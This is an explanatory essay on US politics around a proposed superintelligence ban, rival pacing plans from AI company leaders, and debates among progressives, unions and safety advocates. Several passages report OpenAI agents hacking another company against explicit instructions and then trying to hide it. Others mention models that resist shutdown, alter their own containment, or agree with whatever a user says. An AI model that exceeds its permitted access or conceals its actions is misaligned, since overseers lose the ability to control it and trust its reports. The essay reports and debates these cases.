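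A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce all this, with advice from a board of experts. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. They would also need a charter, meaning a federal license to operate. The department would monitor frontier models during development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

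Removing a capability from a model is hard. Developers can train a model to refuse hacking requests, but the knowledge usually remains, and users often find ways around the refusal. A model that can find and fix security flaws can also exploit them, so if the department required complete removal, developers might have to give up many useful abilities too.

The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it did so by absorbing existing agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year to open, and federal rules often take another year or more to write. A two-year pause seems likely even if everyone cooperates. The pause would slow frontier AI more than the data-center moratorium, because it would stop training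 instead of limiting the supply of chips.

The condition also gives politicians power over how long the pause lasts, because the president would nominate the department's head and the Senate would vote on the nominee. A president who wanted AI development to resume would have a strong incentive to staff the department quickly and write weak rules. A Senate majority that wanted the pause to continue could refuse to confirm anyone.

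### Penalties

A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call a "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government revokes its right to exist, so its owners have to sell or close the business. American companies normally get their charters from a state, so the new federal charter would presumably give the federal government a charter it could revoke.

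As Reason points out, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Models can gain abilities during training that nobody planned, so if the law covered only intentional violations, a developer could say it never meant to build a system that deceives people. Under a recklessness standard, a developer whose last model deceived people would have trouble claiming it saw no risk in training a stronger one.

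The same standard could frighten the people the department most needs to hear from. A safety researcher who finds that a model can help design a weapon has found evidence that the company, and perhaps the researcher, committed a crime. Some would report it anyway, but others might stop looking. Congress could reduce this by protecting people who promptly report what they find.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also less helpful than it seems. A bomb needs rare materials that inspectors can detect, and experts can agree on whether a device is a bomb but not yet on whether an AI system is a superintelligence.

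### Would it ban today's models?

The sponsors have described superintelligence in at least three ways, and their choice of words determines whether current models are legal. The table leaves out the separate test about disempowering humanity.

| Wording | What would count | Would it cover the best models of late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's post on September 3 | A mind smarter than any human, able to operate beyond our control | Probably not |
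| The sponsors' summary on September 3 | A system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Quite possibly |
| The bill, as Stan describes it | A system that beats people in most domains or tasks | Arguably not yet |

The summary has the broadest wording. A system only has to match people, and a "broad range" need not be most of what people do. The ban also covers any system that could "easily" be modified to reach that level, so a company couldn't avoid it by selling a weaker version of a model if a few days of extra training would restore its abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the summary appeared. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that can do most things about as well as people. If the ban had been law, a prosecutor could have cited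 his statement as evidence that it covered Astra.

Changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" and "a broad range" to "most" narrows the definition substantially. The best public model scores 41% on the Remote Labor Index, which might count as matching people across a broad range of work but does not count as exceeding them at most of it. But that score has risen so quickly that the bill's definition might soon cover ordinary commercial products.

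Neither version makes clear which people to compare the system with. A model may write better legal memos than most adults but worse ones than a good lawyer. The result would also depend on which tasks the department chose to test. US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and defendants facing 20 years in prison would raise that argument. The department could make the law clearer by publishing a list of tests and passing scores, but companies would then train their models to stay just below those scores.

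The list of precursor characteristics is a bigger problem for current models. The sponsors say OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and Axios reported that the agents tried to hide the hack, so they seem to have shown two of the banned characteristics. In a September press release quoted by Reason, the sponsors said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which would be a third. The magazine concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' existing models.

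Read literally, the bill would permanently ban any model that can help with AI research or deceive someone. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill, in which the pause is supposed to end with companies building advanced AI under federal charters. Almost any advanced model has these abilities, so there would be nothing left to charter. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, so he evidently expects the department to read the list of banned abilities narrowly. It might, for example, ban only models that can do AI research with almost no human help. But then the officials who interpret the law would make most of the important decisions, and a new president could change those decisions.

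Because the ban covers possession, enforcement would also reach beyond the laboratories. The ban could apply to a university that had downloaded a capable model, or a hospital running one on its own computers. The department could order a company to delete its copies, but it couldn't recover copies that people had already downloaded in other countries.

### What the company leaders propose

Before Sanders's December speech, the leaders of the two best-known AI companies had published their own plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

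Altman and Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

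| | Sanders and Casar | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Superintelligence and its precursors; for a time, all training above 10²⁵ operations | Training that the government judges too risky; for a short time, AI help in building a successor | Models that exceed the current limit |
| Who decides | Congress, then a new department | The government, with outside testers | The laboratories, by agreement |
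| What ends it | Nothing ends the ban; the pause ends once the department is staffed and has issued rules | For the wait, 60 to 90 days | Proof of adequate safeguards |

All three plans accept that a company should sometimes stop. They differ most on what happens when nobody knows whether a system is safe. Under the Sanders bill, development stays paused until officials approve it. Amodei would let it continue unless officials object. Altman and Brockman would leave much of the judgment to companies that lose money by waiting, though their plan does require a company to justify its safeguards.

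Amodei's waiting period would matter more as AI research sped up. If each new model helps build the next and the work normally takes six months, a 60-to-90-day wait lengthens the cycle by a third to a half. If AI cuts the work to a few days, the wait still limits a company to about four to six generations a year. People would have time to study each model before the next one appeared, though Amodei's plan would let the process continue even if they didn't understand what they found.

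OpenAI's plan shares a weakness with the Sanders bill, because both need a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Perplexity is more precise than the bill's vague wording, because two people can calculate the same number, but text prediction matters less than the capabilities the bill tries to measure. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because that can make a model better at tasks without making it better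 at predicting text.

### Should the United States go first?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, liked much of the proposal but opposed it. Marcus (2026) writes in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps even for years, and that the country certainly needs an AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023. He objects to a permanent ban that the United States would adopt alone.

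That objection is stronger against this bill than against the data-center moratorium. A country with a lead of a year or two can pause briefly and stay ahead. But under a permanent ban, China would eventually build the outlawed system if it kept going, however large the American lead had been.

The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements, and would use export controls to make superintelligence harder to build elsewhere. Sanders urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping on a ban the same week that Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks a ban.

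Roll Call reported that some people in the technology industry opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Casar's reply, that voluntary commitments are "not how this works in any other industry", was weaker than the bill itself. It is a good reason for binding rules, but it doesn't explain why the United States should adopt them before China does.

Sanders could have cited a precedent from 1969, when President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. Three years later, both countries signed a treaty banning them. An American ban on superintelligence could help in the same way, because it is hard to ask another government to give up something you are still building. But after signing the treaty, the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. An international ban on superintelligence would need inspections, which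 the 1972 treaty lacked, and the bill can only tell American officials to negotiate for them.

### Is the danger serious enough?

Sanders has acknowledged that he is not an expert and that the experts' fears may be misplaced, but says he would "rather be safe than sorry". This is a reasonable argument when human extinction is possible, even if unlikely. But it holds only if the ban makes extinction less likely, so it can't settle the disagreement with Marcus, who thinks a ban by one country goes too far.

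Other critics, including some progressives, say that talk of an AI apocalypse is itself hype for the industry. The summer's incidents made it harder to dismiss the whole subject as marketing, since the companies were reporting embarrassing failures. In the December speech, Sanders also relied on weaker evidence. He cited recent outages that had disrupted banks, air travel and email as a possible sign of worse to come, although the Trump administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks.

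Reason also complained that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they had done. Sanders's favorite comparisons leave him open to this objection. He told the Senate that the government would investigate a toy that killed children and shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, but in both cases officials act after someone is hurt. Drug approval would be a better comparison because it comes before a sale, and waiting for proof of harm makes no sense if a single failure could be impossible to reverse.

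### A narrower bill

Even some people who want strong action on superintelligence have not endorsed the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that Congress needed a more measured approach. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a much milder bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, appeared on the day of the first announcement. It would have a federal agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams noted that companies would be free to ignore them.

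In November Casar began to promote an intermediate measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that Congress should pass it, and he thought some Republicans might support it. The day before he first posted the idea, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" if that process had no constraints, as Giella reported.

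A skinny bill would avoid the argument over what counts as smarter than a human. It would also bring Casar closer to Amodei, whose waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement too, though Casar wants to stop it until people have better control and Amodei would only slow it down. But Casar would still have to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill mentions once without defining. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, so Congress would have to decide how much of that work a model could do before the law required a person to take over.

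## Which progressives and unions hold back, and why?

Many people on the left want to restrain the AI industry but don't share Sanders's fear of losing control of AI. Some think he believes the companies' advertising. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, his partner on the data-center bill, talks more about surveillance, deepfakes and a financial bubble. Unions have mostly focused on how employers use AI, and some of their members build data centers for a living. The critics underestimate what AI can do, but several of their objections don't depend on that.

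### The charge that Sanders repeats industry hype

Paris Marx, a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Sanders that the country should stop building data centers. But in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, Marx (2026) argued that Sanders had accepted AI companies' exaggerated claims about their products. The article appeared in The Nation in July and on the blog Disconnect.

Marx's best example is a video from March 2026 in which Sanders interviewed Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for nine minutes. He asked it about privacy and democracy, and whether it would back his moratorium. Claude's answers agreed with the slant of his questions, but this was very weak evidence because chatbots often agree with whoever is talking to them. Sanders's staff had made a similar mistake when they asked ChatGPT which jobs would disappear.

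Marx also objected to the opening of Sanders's June op-ed, which called AI almost certainly the most transformational technology in history. Someone who believes that will ask how to protect workers and share the wealth, as Sanders did with his stock tax, but there may be much less wealth to share if the companies are exaggerating.

In Marx's view, they are. Marx borrows the writer Ted Chiang's description of chatbots as "autocomplete on steroids", meaning that they match a prompt to patterns in their training data without understanding it. Marx argues that engineers can't eliminate chatbots' errors, that businesses are cutting back on AI because it doesn't pay, and that bosses use it as an excuse for layoffs. Marx wants politicians to address harms that are already happening. Chatbots have coached people toward suicide and isolated them from friends and family, and other AI tools have made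 it easy to create sexual images of people without their consent.

LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* makes a similar case from the field of law and political economy. It predicts a crisis caused by people overestimating AI. It argues that even politicians who distrust the industry overlook the bubble because they have accepted the industry's claim that AI is about to transform everything. The sociologist Alex Hanna also wants people to worry less about doomsday. In CECE's *Stop Worrying About AI Doomsday. Worry About This* (2026), a podcast episode from American University, she discussed centralized power, hidden and exploited labor, and environmental harm.

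Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". He said many people in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance, which managers use to replace workers, watch them and make their jobs worse. Treating the machine itself as the threat shifts some of the blame away from the manager who bought it. Employers who tell workers that AI could do their jobs are also often trying to hold down their pay, and Sanders makes that threat more believable when he repeats it.

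### Is AI less capable than the companies claim?

The critics often claim both that AI is far less capable than its makers advertise and that talk of a future catastrophe diverts attention from present harm. People can hold either view without the other.

The results of 2026 contradict the claim about capability. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude in November to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Claude couldn't have retrieved the proof from its training data, because no proof existed. Others can check the proof without trusting Anthropic, because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it in *Lean verification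 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Progress in software has been just as hard to reconcile with the view that AI is only autocomplete. METR measures the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at least half the time. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. AI agents' success rate on paid freelance projects also rose from 2.5% to 41% in about a year, which doesn't fit the view that the technology is merely oversold.

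Marx is partly right about errors. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know. But in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), the firm reported a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Models still make mistakes, but developers can evidently greatly reduce this kind.

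The economic objections are stronger. Some employers probably blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that works. Railways transformed the nineteenth-century economy and still ruined many of their investors. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence of what the models can do.

High capability doesn't prove that Sanders is right about loss of control, since a model can be very good at mathematics and still follow instructions. But the critics need a better argument than the companies' motives, because a warning can help sales and still be true, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about loss of control before OpenAI existed.

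"Criti-hype" is criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Some of the replies to this charge have come from the left. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an article for Jacobin, Phillips (2026) accepts that the hype exists but argues that the danger does too, pointing to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face despite explicit instructions not to use the open internet. Phillips wants unions and government regulators to confront the danger together, in a "pincer movement", without treating whistleblowers as "tech bros" or construction workers as "class traitors".

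### The question of attention

The argument for putting present harms first doesn't depend on doubting AI's abilities. Someone can accept that AI proves theorems and still think Congress should first help a teenager whose classmates have made a deepfake of her. She is already being harmed, and legislators have a fair idea of how to help her, whereas nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. Talk of a distant catastrophe may also benefit an AI company if it makes the product seem important and requires nothing of the company today.

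That last point applies better to vague warnings than to Sanders's bill, which would immediately stop much of the industry's most valuable work. Congress can also pass a deepfake law and a safety law in the same year. Whether one concern pushes out the other depends on how voters, journalists and members of Congress spend their time, and evidence about what the models can do won't settle it.

### Ocasio-Cortez's different emphasis

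Marx prefers Ocasio-Cortez's approach because she listens to people AI has already hurt. She has helped lead the effort to let deepfake victims hold the creators accountable. In November 2025 she warned about "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that can develop during long conversations with a chatbot.

She also worries that the AI boom will end in a financial crash. "Should this bubble pop, we should not be entertaining a bailout," she told a House hearing, Common Dreams reported. She objected to rescuing AI companies while ordinary Americans were denied health care. In March 2026, according to Latin Times (2026), she urged politicians, especially Democrats, to pledge not to take "AI money", which she said the industry was using to buy influence before the midterms.

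Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, another leading progressive, has a similar concern. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event* (2026), she acknowledged that AI has enormous potential but said, "I know a bubble when I see one." She compared the industry's borrowing to the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis and called for reforms to protect families and small businesses from a crash.

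The risk of a crash gives Ocasio-Cortez a reason to halt construction even if AI isn't especially powerful. Her complaint about immigration authorities using AI for surveillance doesn't depend on powerful AI either, because a fairly ordinary system can search photographs or track a phone.

When Axios asked in August 2026 about halting AI technology itself, her chief of staff, Mike Casca, declined to comment. A month later, the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen reported that she regards the fear of evil AI robots as a distraction from the industry's dangerous financial speculation and corruption (Grasaas-Stavenes, 2026, *Langer ut mot KI-gambling*). Casca's refusal could have been caution on behalf of a possible presidential candidate, but the report suggests something closer to disagreement. The newspaper paraphrased her in Norwegian, so her own words may have been milder.

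Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's record isn't entirely consistent. In a June statement from her office, she spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", by which she may mean severe damage to society, a broader category than extinction. Her bill also mentions threats to "the future of humanity", which the statement does not. She has been willing to lead a bill that mentions this danger among many others, but has not made it her own cause.

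### The 2028 contenders

Like Ocasio-Cortez, other possible candidates avoided the question. Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None embraced it, almost none criticized it, and only one answered directly. About half didn't respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg.

Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to objecting. He asked, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He wanted to use the pause to plan for the country's energy needs, so he seems to have been thinking more about data centers than about uncontrollable AI.

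Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut was much harsher about the industry but no clearer about a pause. His office replied to Axios with an essay he had written after visiting Silicon Valley, where he found few "American values" guiding AI development. "Any talk about ethical or moral AI is just whitewash," he wrote. He didn't say in the reply whether he wanted to halt the technology, regulate it or break up the companies.

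Several others talked about electricity or local consent to data centers. Senators Cory Booker and Chris Van Hollen cited a bill to make data centers pay their own energy costs, and a spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly said communities should be able to refuse the facilities. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had revoked data centers' tax breaks. Focusing on data centers let these politicians sound tough on the industry without taking a position on AI itself. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought Democrats were being "overly cautious" and guessed that some were waiting for the midterm results.

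Ro Khanna has changed his position the most since then. In April he insisted that he was not a doomer. In August he didn't directly address Sanders's proposal, but said that developers should follow the principles of Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. By late September he was warning of "a civilizational extinction risk" (Stan 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*) and planning a Human Control Over AI Act.

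His bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license the training and release of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled a kill switch or other safeguard could face criminal penalties. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, so insurers could make it very expensive to release a model they thought was too dangerous.

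Khanna's plan is narrower than the Sanders–Casar ban because it would let a company resume self-improvement once the agency was satisfied. He said he wanted to "give voice to the AI safety community", and he had consulted METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI systems. He had also called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", as Roll Call reported. He changed his mind after the summer's hacking incidents, though the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the change.

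### What unions want

Unions have won their clearest victories on AI through contracts. Hollywood's actors and writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. According to Understanding AI, studios now need an actor's consent to make a digital replica and have to pay for it. They can't replace writers with generative AI or make them revise AI-generated scripts, work that would pay less than original writing. Writers may use AI themselves if the company agrees.

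These contracts limit what an employer may do with AI, however capable it is, so a union can negotiate them without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. But the contracts depend on the threat of a strike, which works only if the employer still needs the workers. If AI became good enough to make films that audiences liked without actors or writers, a studio with no union contract could compete without hiring any. Unions therefore have a reason to care how capable AI becomes, even if they never think about human extinction.

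In 2024 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The endorsement shows that a union can support frontier safety legislation as well as its members' contracts. It doesn't show that actors rank catastrophic harm above their contracts, because an endorsement demands much less of a union than a strike does.

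The labor movement as a whole has no comparable demand. In the spring of 2026, Merchant doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, could say clearly what it wanted from AI policy. This was a guess, and the federation might dispute it. But he also said that the movement was struggling to turn its worries into clear goals. A likely reason is that the AFL-CIO represents both actors who want to limit AI and electricians who wire the data centers it runs in.

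Workers in the building trades have the most to lose from a construction halt. Critics of data centers often point out that most of the jobs don't last. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* describes many of them as temporary construction work or low-paid subcontracting. This is a good argument against giving a developer tax breaks in return for permanent jobs, but it is less persuasive to electricians. Construction jobs always end when the building is finished, so electricians care about whether another project follows.

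Sanders's moratorium would stop half-built projects. It promises union jobs at future data centers, but those jobs depend on Congress first settling climate policy and job displacement, and construction workers need income in the meantime. A ban on superintelligence would threaten these workers less directly, because companies would still need data centers for ordinary AI. They would probably need fewer, though, since much of the current investment is a bet on far more capable systems.

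### Environmentalists who want limits to last

Some environmentalists think a moratorium asks for too little. The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, which opposes endless economic growth, has proposed a "Limits to AI Act" that would put lasting restrictions on the technology. Kirsten Stade's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), published by Resilience, starts with the summer's rogue agents and the risk to humanity's existence before turning to energy, water, noise and air pollution. Unlike Marx, Stade treats future catastrophe and present harm as reasons for the same law.

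The article emphasizes how large data centers have become. In 2010 the largest could draw 0.1 gigawatts. Some now draw as much as 2 gigawatts, enough for 1.6 million homes, and Nvidia has announced plans for one about 100 times the size of the largest in 2010. Better safety testing wouldn't make a data center that size acceptable to someone who thinks the economy already uses too much energy, but a frontier safety advocate might be happy to see it open once researchers had learned to control the models inside. The two could support the same halt and still disagree about whether it should ever end.

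Others on the left think this focus on buildings is a mistake. Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?* says that agriculture accounts for 90% of the fresh water people consume and data centers for 0.1%, and that many large data centers use about as much water as a golf course. The article accepts that data centers can do serious local harm and doesn't oppose moratoriums, but it criticizes campaigners for ignoring what it considers the larger problem of capitalism, American power and the overuse of the planet's resources. Readers who agree may see a halt to construction as a fairly minor reform.

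### Who supports what

Support for one of Sanders's proposals doesn't reliably predict support for the others. Casar leads the superintelligence ban in the House but was not among the moratorium bill's nine original cosponsors. That doesn't mean he opposes a moratorium, since members often support bills they haven't cosponsored. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wasn't an original cosponsor either, but the day after the midterms she called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence as the party's first priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

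| | Halt to data-center construction | Pause on advanced AI | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greg Casar | Not an original cosponsor | Yes | Yes |
| Yassamin Ansari | Not an original cosponsor | Yes | Yes |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Yes | Office declined to comment | Reportedly calls fear of evil robots a distraction |
| Ro Khanna | In three states | For self-improving AI, until an agency approves it | Would license frontier models instead |
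| Chris Murphy | No direct answer | No direct answer | No direct answer |
| Paris Marx | Yes | Doubts the danger | Doubts the danger |

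## Why do some safety advocates welcome this alliance and others fear it?

Frontier safety advocates disagree about whether to ally with Sanders and the wider backlash against AI. Supporters of an alliance say that safety advocates are too few to get a law passed, and that people angry about jobs and data centers have the votes. Opponents expect those larger groups to write the law and leave out the parts that would prevent loss of control. Some of the opponents' forecasts have turned out wrong, since Sanders put loss of control at the center of his September bill and a few moderates offered milder bills. But Congress hasn't yet had to choose between the allies' demands, so nobody knows whether the opponents' main warning was right.

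### The search for voters

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the people who marched in San Francisco in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. Some of their signs would have puzzled a passerby, such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a reference to the chips used to train AI models. The march drew about 200 people. The month before, nearly 200 had packed a commissioners' meeting in Lee County, North Carolina, to demand a moratorium on a single data center, according to The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*.

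Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the people most hurt by a problem will fight hardest against it. He told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers can draw a crowd in a way that conversations among rich technology workers about extinction can't.

People who come to local meetings to defend their land and water would not necessarily come out for AI safety. The Lee County data center, for example, was meant for cryptocurrency mining and would have run on gas from fracking above unmapped coal mines, so residents had plenty of reasons to object that had nothing to do with AI.

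John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, is mainly concerned about extinction but accepts that people will start from other worries. He wants to "take side roads to get to the destination", talking to parents about chatbots and to neighbors about the data center behind the school before moving on to systems that nobody can control. McCoy makes a similar point about people worried about their jobs: "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

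There is little evidence that many people who worry about AI taking jobs would come to worry about loss of control. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports an experiment in several countries that tested competing political arguments about the economic effects of AI. The arguments changed which policies people preferred but made them less willing to take part in political action. The experiment didn't test whether worry about jobs leads to worry about loss of control, but it suggests that a campaign might persuade people without turning them into activists.

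McCoy's best argument is that organized groups will decide what goes into the AI laws he expects Congress to pass sooner or later. Safety advocates tried working quietly with officials, but much of what they won didn't last. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and with testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, even though its demands were fairly modest.

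Joining the coalition against AI doesn't guarantee safety advocates influence within it. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition. It noted that Sanders had discussed existential risk at length when he announced the data-center bill, and that Ocasio-Cortez had not. If she succeeded him as leader of the populist left, the concern about existential risk might disappear.

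A reader replied that safety advocates should earn the left's trust by making trades. The reader thinks Sanders is believable on extinction partly because he also takes up environmental complaints that safety advocates consider unimportant, which shows people that he isn't trying to promote the industry.

That trust is scarce. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development". Many safety researchers do work at the companies they worry about, and fear of AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, has said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

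### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, the Carnegie fellow who opposes government stakes in AI companies, has been the most persistent critic of an alliance. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued in September 2025 that a popular campaign would probably do more harm than good, even for people who care only about preventing catastrophe.

He argues that nobody knows much about which safety laws would work, and that the useful rules change as the technology does. A small group of experts can change its demands quickly, but a mass movement can't, because its members join for a specific demand and may see any change as a betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union did very well with one fixed goal, but its supporters had little else in common and didn't move on together to another cause.

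Leicht gave the example of an outdated demand to limit training runs to around 10²⁵ operations, which he said would already be unworkable. A year later, Sanders and Casar chose that same number for their temporary pause. This supports his argument, but a movement could instead demand a regulator with the power to update the threshold.

He also argues that AI safety campaigners cannot see whether they are succeeding, because no one can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can switch from seat belts to speed limits and still show their supporters that they are making progress. An apparent victory on AI could even make things worse. If companies stopped releasing their most powerful models but kept using them internally, the public might relax as the danger grew.

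Since the hacking incidents of summer 2026, campaigners have been able to count them. They could also track which laboratories let in outside inspectors. Neither measures the risk of catastrophe well, and a company could report fewer incidents by looking for them less carefully.

Leicht thinks a movement with shifting demands and no visible results will drift toward causes that are easier to explain, such as inequality, the environment or dislike of big technology companies. He made this argument more specific in *Press Play To Continue* in March 2026, after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, writing that nearly every other group in the coalition had a bigger lobby than the safety advocates. If the sponsors had to drop something to win votes, they might give up the export ban or the limits on what companies do internally. They would also want a victory before the presidential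 primaries, so they would be tempted to leave the hardest parts for later.

A partial law is better than none on most issues, but Leicht thinks a pause is an exception because it depends on an enforceable international treaty, which is the hardest part to get. Without a treaty, he expects development to move abroad, beyond the reach of American voters.

That summer he gave ChinaTalk a clearer example of the conflict. People who fear for their jobs want to keep AI out of the workplace, but they may not mind if a company keeps building better models and uses them only in its own laboratory, which is what many safety advocates fear most. Both groups could march for a "pause" and still want opposite laws.

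The most direct reply is *contra leicht on ai pauses*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety advocates. It argues that the movement against AI is happening regardless of Leicht's view, so safety advocates should join and steer it. Some of them would welcome the delay from a data-center moratorium even without the other measures. The essay also mocks the idea that safety advocates will have exactly enough power to do damage but not enough to get what they want.

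A group could easily make an idea popular without being able to control the final wording of a law, which takes much more power.

Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous the present course is. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years will gladly accept a flawed law that gains a few months. Leicht thinks things are going better than anyone could reasonably have expected, because democracies control most of the supply chain, several companies compete at the frontier, and those companies all need enormous data centers that governments can keep track of. He sees more to lose from a disruption, so he wants any intervention to be precise.

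Leicht's last objection is to movements that somebody has paid to create. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Leicht credits the vote to popular opposition that senators believed was real and that Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn helped bring to their attention. If wealthy safety donors had organized that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as fake. Leicht doubts that senators care much about winning over a few thousand activists. He thinks senators pay attention to them because their views may reflect those of many other voters, which would be harder to judge if the activists had been organized by paid staff.

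Opponents have tried this line of attack. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to warn people about AI as "propaganda" fueled by "unaccountable dark money", and others have blamed Chinese propaganda for the opposition to data centers. The attack doesn't seem to have worked, since candidates in both parties still moved toward the protesters. If anything, this is a reason to ally with the residents already turning up at county meetings, because residents were fighting data centers before any national group took an interest.

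In *Seductive Salience*, published in April 2026, Leicht wrote that safety advocates should have worked out in advance what a democratic socialist could sensibly propose about AI and workers. Instead, he thought, they had drawn Sanders in with rhetoric and ended up with a badly designed bill. He conceded that they had really contributed to what Sanders was saying, and that this "sounds a lot like success". Leicht is open to other kinds of alliance. He praised Encode, a youth organization that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material, and suggested similar groups for workers and artists.

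### Would AI safety become a left-wing cause?

Nat Purser feared that the moratorium bill would have this effect, and she thought its political side effects would matter more than its contents. She said in Asterisk that AI safety needed support from both parties. But she also thought the bill might push Republicans to think harder about governing AI, and she didn't claim to know which would happen.

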